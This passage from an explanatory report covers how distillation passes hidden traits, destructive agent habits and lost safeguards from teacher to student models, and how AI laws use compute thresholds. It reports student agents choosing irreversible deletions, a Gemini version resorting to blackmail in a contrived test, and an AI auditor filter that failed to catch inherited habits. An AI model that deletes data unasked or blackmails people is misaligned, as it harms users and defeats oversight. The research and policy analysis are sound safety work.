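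Distillation can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, the students' misalignment fell almost to the original model's level with every training method they tested. Good behaviour transferred more completely than bad behaviour, possibly because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them. A student without that training might benefit less.

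### Destructive habits in agents

An inherited habit can do more damage in an agent, because an agent acts as well as writes. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". The student trained on the remaining plans.

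The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or choose a reversible action. In a second test, the student could investigate before acting, and the environment carried out its actions. Two other students served as controls. One student's teacher had trained on unrelated harmless tasks, and the other's had trained on the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

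| Model | Destructive first choice in a single plan | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, teacher trained on unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student, teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the effect in the first test did not come from the teacher's habit. Training on short plans taught students to act at once, and their first action was sometimes destructive. When agents could investigate first, the controls stayed fairly close to the original model, but the student of the deleting teacher still destroyed something in a third of its episodes.

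The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% on the first test. The filter also discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the selection of surviving tasks might itself have carried information. This cannot fully explain the effect, because with larger Qwen models the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still transferred. At 32 billion parameters, the rate was 22.8%, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

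Adding an AI auditor as a second filter did not lower the average rate, and the auditor removed only one of the 1,200 plans it read. However, students almost always obeyed an explicit ban on deletion. They also did not inherit a habit that the teacher showed only after a trigger phrase, though the researchers had instilled that habit less strongly in the teacher.

Similar problems occur in commercial training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. The model was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both problems largely to the teacher model that had written the training answers. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing those answers with another teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts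 did not. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they consider, and they have not identified which features of the data carry the traits.

### Making a removed skill stay removed

Distillation can also leave out a capability that a developer wants to remove. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability, often only suppresses it. The parameters can still hold most of what the model needs, and a little fine-tuning brings the capability back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that fine-tuning.

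Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed a skill in a model, then used that model as the teacher for a student with random starting parameters. In one experiment they suppressed Korean in models that had learned Korean and English, and in another they suppressed part of the models' arithmetic. The student learns to behave like the teacher, including its failures, but does not receive the parameters that stored the hidden skill. The researchers then retrained three models on the missing skill: the teacher, the student and a model that had never seen the unwanted material. They found that distillation made the removal more lasting.

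The student's random start matters because fine-tuning a copy of the suppressed model would keep the parameters in which the skill might survive, along with the conditions for subliminal learning. But starting again takes a lot of compute. The student in these experiments trained on the same dataset and for the same number of steps as the original model, so a developer would have to repeat pretraining and also run the teacher throughout. The experiments used narrow skills that are easy to separate from the rest of the data. A skill such as hacking, however, overlaps with ordinary programming, so a teacher that still programs well would pass on much of what hacking requires.

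### Which effects cross model families

Ordinary skills pass easily between model families, as the Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1 showed. Safeguards can be lost whatever the student's family, because distillation doesn't copy the company's filters and the student doesn't learn refusals that are missing from its training data. Whether hidden traits transfer depends much more on how closely the teacher and student are related.

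Tang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, training students on numbers from biased teachers under many settings. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table also gives the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
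| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, which Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested was necessary, but the effect is then usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between model families, and Blank and colleagues found none from OLMo to Qwen. For instance, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%.

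Preferences transferred more easily in on-policy distillation, doing so in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of that transfer was visible, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even when the text was about something else. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, almost nothing transferred from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A rival that sees only a closed model's text, and not its probabilities, could not use this method.

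Ordinary prose can also pass a teacher's preferences to a student from another model family, even after filtering. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes this to faint traces of meaning that people and AI judges can often find in the text. The evidence that destructive habits transfer between families is mixed. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose a destructive action 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three students did so only 3.6% of the time.

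When a company distils a rival's model into its own, its model is therefore likely to gain skills but not safeguards, and to inherit few of the rival model's hidden traits. Those traits are a greater risk when a company uses one version of its own model to train another.

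## Safety testing when capability spreads to smaller models

A distilled model can have its teacher's dangerous skills without its safeguards, so testing only the teacher misses part of the risk. But there are too many models to test them all thoroughly. Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on compute thresholds, which place legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability, because much of a distilled model's ability comes from the compute used to train its teacher.

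### Which models the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

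The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But providers need not count the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation.

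The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines may also have changed, because Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, though it describes no change to how they treat distillation.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for its smaller variants. The Commission does treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model, and it counts the compute behind any parameters a student starts from. The teacher's compute would therefore count towards a student cut down from it, like Nvidia's Minitron. It probably would not count towards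 a student with its own pretraining run, because the exemption for the teacher's training applies even if the two count as the same model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers of these models must publish basic information about them, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped the attorney general's power to change which developers it covers, so extending it to distilled models would take a new law.

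New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amended version, signed on March 27, 2026, removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's frontier AI law.

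Buying a frontier model's answers does not bring a company under the New York law either. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other developers' models are not "frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents involving a frontier model, so the law does not seem to require the teacher's developer to assess what a student model below the threshold could do.

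| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Can it cover a model below the threshold? | Yes, for example if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| Teacher's training compute | Need not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Compute for synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

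All three laws add up compute when a developer continues training the same parameters, but they don't include the teacher's training compute when a student model learns only from the teacher's outputs.

### A student below the threshold

Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Another company pretrains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It then has the teacher write 40 billion tokens of answers and fine-tunes the student on the best 10 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two.

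| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward the student's total in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 200 billion × 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the answers | 2 × 200 billion × 40 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | Yes, unless the answers are public |
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Yes |

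The teacher exceeds all three thresholds. The student's total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 36% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than 4% of the American ones. Counting the synthetic data adds less than half a percent. The student would reach the EU threshold only if the teacher wrote about 14 trillion tokens and the same share was kept for training. A company that buys answers from a closed model cannot properly calculate the compute used to generate them, because it does not know the model's size.

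The result changes if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. Running the teacher on all 20 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Commission's general rule seems to count this compute. The student's total would then be 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The EU rule may therefore cover a company that distils its own model this way but miss a rival that trains a student on that model's answers.

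Another company could download the pretrained student and carry out only the last two steps. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025), it would become responsible for the model as a new provider only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP here, and the two steps use about 1.8 × 10²², or 1.5% of the threshold. The company could therefore add a dangerous skill without taking on any of a provider's duties.

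New York's original clause might not have covered the student either. Training it would cost about $4 million, below the clause's $5 million minimum, if GPU time cost $2 per hour, as DeepSeek assumed, and NVIDIA H100 chips ran at half their peak speed. The original law also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Removing the clause therefore matters mainly for large companies' more expensive students.

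### Frontier tests as early warning

Missing student models in safety testing would matter less if tests of frontier models showed early enough what the student models will soon be able to do. The early-warning window is the time between when testers discover a dangerous skill and when it appears in models that no company controls. Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, which would limit regulators' options.

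The table shows how long the window could be. In each case the leading developer finishes a model with the skill in month 0. The first case assumes lags of six months for open-weight models and ten months for models that run on a gaming graphics card, in line with estimates from public benchmarks. The changes in the other cases are invented.

| Case | Testers find the skill | Open-weight models have it | Models on a gaming card have it | Warning |
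|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers get the model at once | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 6 and 10 months |
| The skill takes followers longer to learn | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 14 | 9 and 14 months |
| Developer withholds the model for four months, also from testers | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 2 and 6 months |
| Developer withholds it from everyone but testers, and followers need it as a teacher | Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 14 | 10 and 14 months |

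Access to a capability is easier to control while only very large open-weight models have it. A company that hosts such a model can refuse a suspicious customer, but that customer won't need a host once a model with the same capability can run on a gaming graphics card.

Withholding a model can shorten or lengthen the time testers have to prepare before followers catch up. If a model is withheld for four months, testers lose four months of warning when they have no access to it and followers can progress without it. They gain four months to prepare when they have access and followers need the model's outputs. The last row is an optimistic case, because followers can often learn almost as much from a somewhat weaker teacher model.

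The American laws provide some warning about withheld models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A skill discovered just after one report could go unreported until the next, leaving only three months of a six-month window. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training starts. But that notice concerns compute and cannot include skills nobody has discovered yet.

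Even for a known model such as Claude Mythos Preview, it is very uncertain when other models will catch up. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, as they did in AISI's hacking tests, they would have matched its hacking skills between August and November 2026, given its announcement in April. By scaling01's forecast, Chinese models would match its general capability after 11 months, in March 2027. People responsible for repairing software should plan for the earlier date, because preparing too early usually does less harm than being late.

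### Official and private tests of open-weight models

Early warning also requires testing the follower models to check whether they have acquired the skill. The US government's CAISI tests leading Chinese models after their release. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had put the lag at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The company has a reason to make its lag look short, but a defender who relies on the longer estimate could act several months too late.

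CAISI combines its results on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds of solving each one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve 91% of them.

The hacking score in CAISI's preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 is especially uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which test how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. If a model solved half of 41 equally hard tasks, the 95% interval would run from roughly 35% to 65%, or about 110 points in either direction on CAISI's scale. The benchmark also covers only one part of hacking, while the other models' scores were based on more kinds of tasks.

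An official warning should also specify the kind of attack. AISI measured a longer lag on long hacking exercises, so short attacks may become widely possible well before long ones do.

These government tests mostly cover open-weight models that are much too large to run on a gaming graphics card. CAISI included an 80-billion-parameter Alibaba model for comparison in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, but even that is twice the limit for a small model.

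In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Noah Lebovic (2026) tested models, including a truly small one, on ten scenarios in which they had to find and exploit security flaws that Lebovic's team had already discovered. One scenario was an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them. Each model had budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

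GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed it on the evaluation. A small Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop when compressed, also outperformed Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Small Qwen models of the previous generation could not complete the evaluation. A skill can therefore go from absent to useful in a single release, so tests of small models alone give little advance warning.

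The comparison is limited because nobody has proved that these models learned from Opus 4.6, and because a closed model's safeguards can lower its score on hacking tests. Lebovic also says the small model cannot replace Opus in general, and that two newer American models beat GLM 5.1. But the results are good evidence that a tester cannot assume a small model is weaker than an older frontier model at every dangerous task.

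Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. It trained one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions did worse than its closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. The paper also reports that they may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance open-weight capabilities.

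This kind of test suits open-weight models because it measures what a determined user could get from the weights. Comparing a new model with other open-weight models is less reassuring, because every release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the risk after ten releases may be far higher than at the start. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's own risk level, avoids this problem.

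### Capability-based triggers

A law could attach duties to any model that can perform a specified dangerous task, however little compute was used to train it. It would cover student models without requiring anyone to prove which teacher model they were distilled from.

The EU already has part of such a rule, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A small model that in 2027 matches the hacking skill of 2026's frontier models might not qualify, even though it could still break into a computer that nobody had updated. The Commission can also consider a model's impact when deciding whether to designate it, but a fixed list of dangerous tasks would be clearer.

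The main objection to a capability threshold is that a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing. Compute is known in advance, but a capability may appear only after training or when a user adds better tools. Regulators could reduce the amount of testing by screening many models with a short test and fully evaluating only those that do well. The EU could start screening at 10²³ FLOP, which it already uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The student model in the example has 36 times that much compute. However, many harmless models would also pass this threshold, and a short test can miss a skill that appears only with more effort.

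Another option is to include the teacher's compute in the student's total. This is simple when a company distils its own model, but difficult otherwise. A rival may not know how much compute a closed teacher took, and a company that distilled without permission is unlikely to report it. Text from other models is also common online, so nearly every developer trains on some of it unintentionally. The Commission exempts public synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The teacher's compute is also a poor guide to the student's ability, because a stronger teacher can produce a worse student.

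Pressure on the EU threshold may well be to raise it rather than lower it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. A higher threshold would focus attention on the largest models but miss more student models, unless the Commission also used its power to designate models individually. In February, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

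Any threshold also depends on providers reporting honest figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to check providers' claims about compute and test results. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so even an honest estimate could place the student that learned from its teacher's probabilities, at 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold.

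### Testing each student separately

A student model can lose its teacher's refusals, acquire hidden traits or, as in Lebovic's tests, outperform its alleged teacher at a dangerous task. These are reasons to test the student itself. Small models also take less compute to run, so testers can make many attempts and try the harmful fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

Safety testing is difficult because there are so many student models. Fine-tuning one of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter students took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost little more than $2,000 at the prices used above. Thousands of people could afford to make such a model, and a thorough evaluation could cost more than the training. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still few and may use inconsistent methods. A requirement to test every student would burden small developers and researchers most, and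 people with harmful intentions would ignore it.

Testing a selection of models makes more sense than testing every one. The best candidates are student models trained on text about hacking or biology and the most capable base models of each size, since others will build on those base models. Retesting matters most after a new generation of small models comes out, when abilities may jump. The original developer should do these tests before release, because the EU can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market but cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

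### Preparing for the skill's arrival

If a skill will reach home computers, governments and companies can use the time before it does to reduce the harm it could cause. They can repair software, replace equipment that no longer gets updates, and get better at detecting attacks. Project Glasswing did this for software flaws by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Such preparation works against any model with the skill, including models that are unregulated and that officials haven't tested.

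Preparing defences can also be expensive, and much of the cost falls on people who had no part in building the model. A large software company can repair its products within weeks, but a hospital may need years to replace old machines. Defending against biological threats is harder still, because a country cannot develop and distribute a vaccine against every possible pathogen in six months. Where defence is slow, early warning is not enough, and developers would have to keep the dangerous capability out of open-weight models for longer.

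Defenders also have to receive the warning. New York exempts the summaries of internal risk assessments from its public records law, though officials may share them with other government bodies. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could help attackers, but a hospital or small software company can hardly prepare for a threat that only the developer and the state know about. Officials could announce the type of attack and when it is likely to arrive without explaining how it works.
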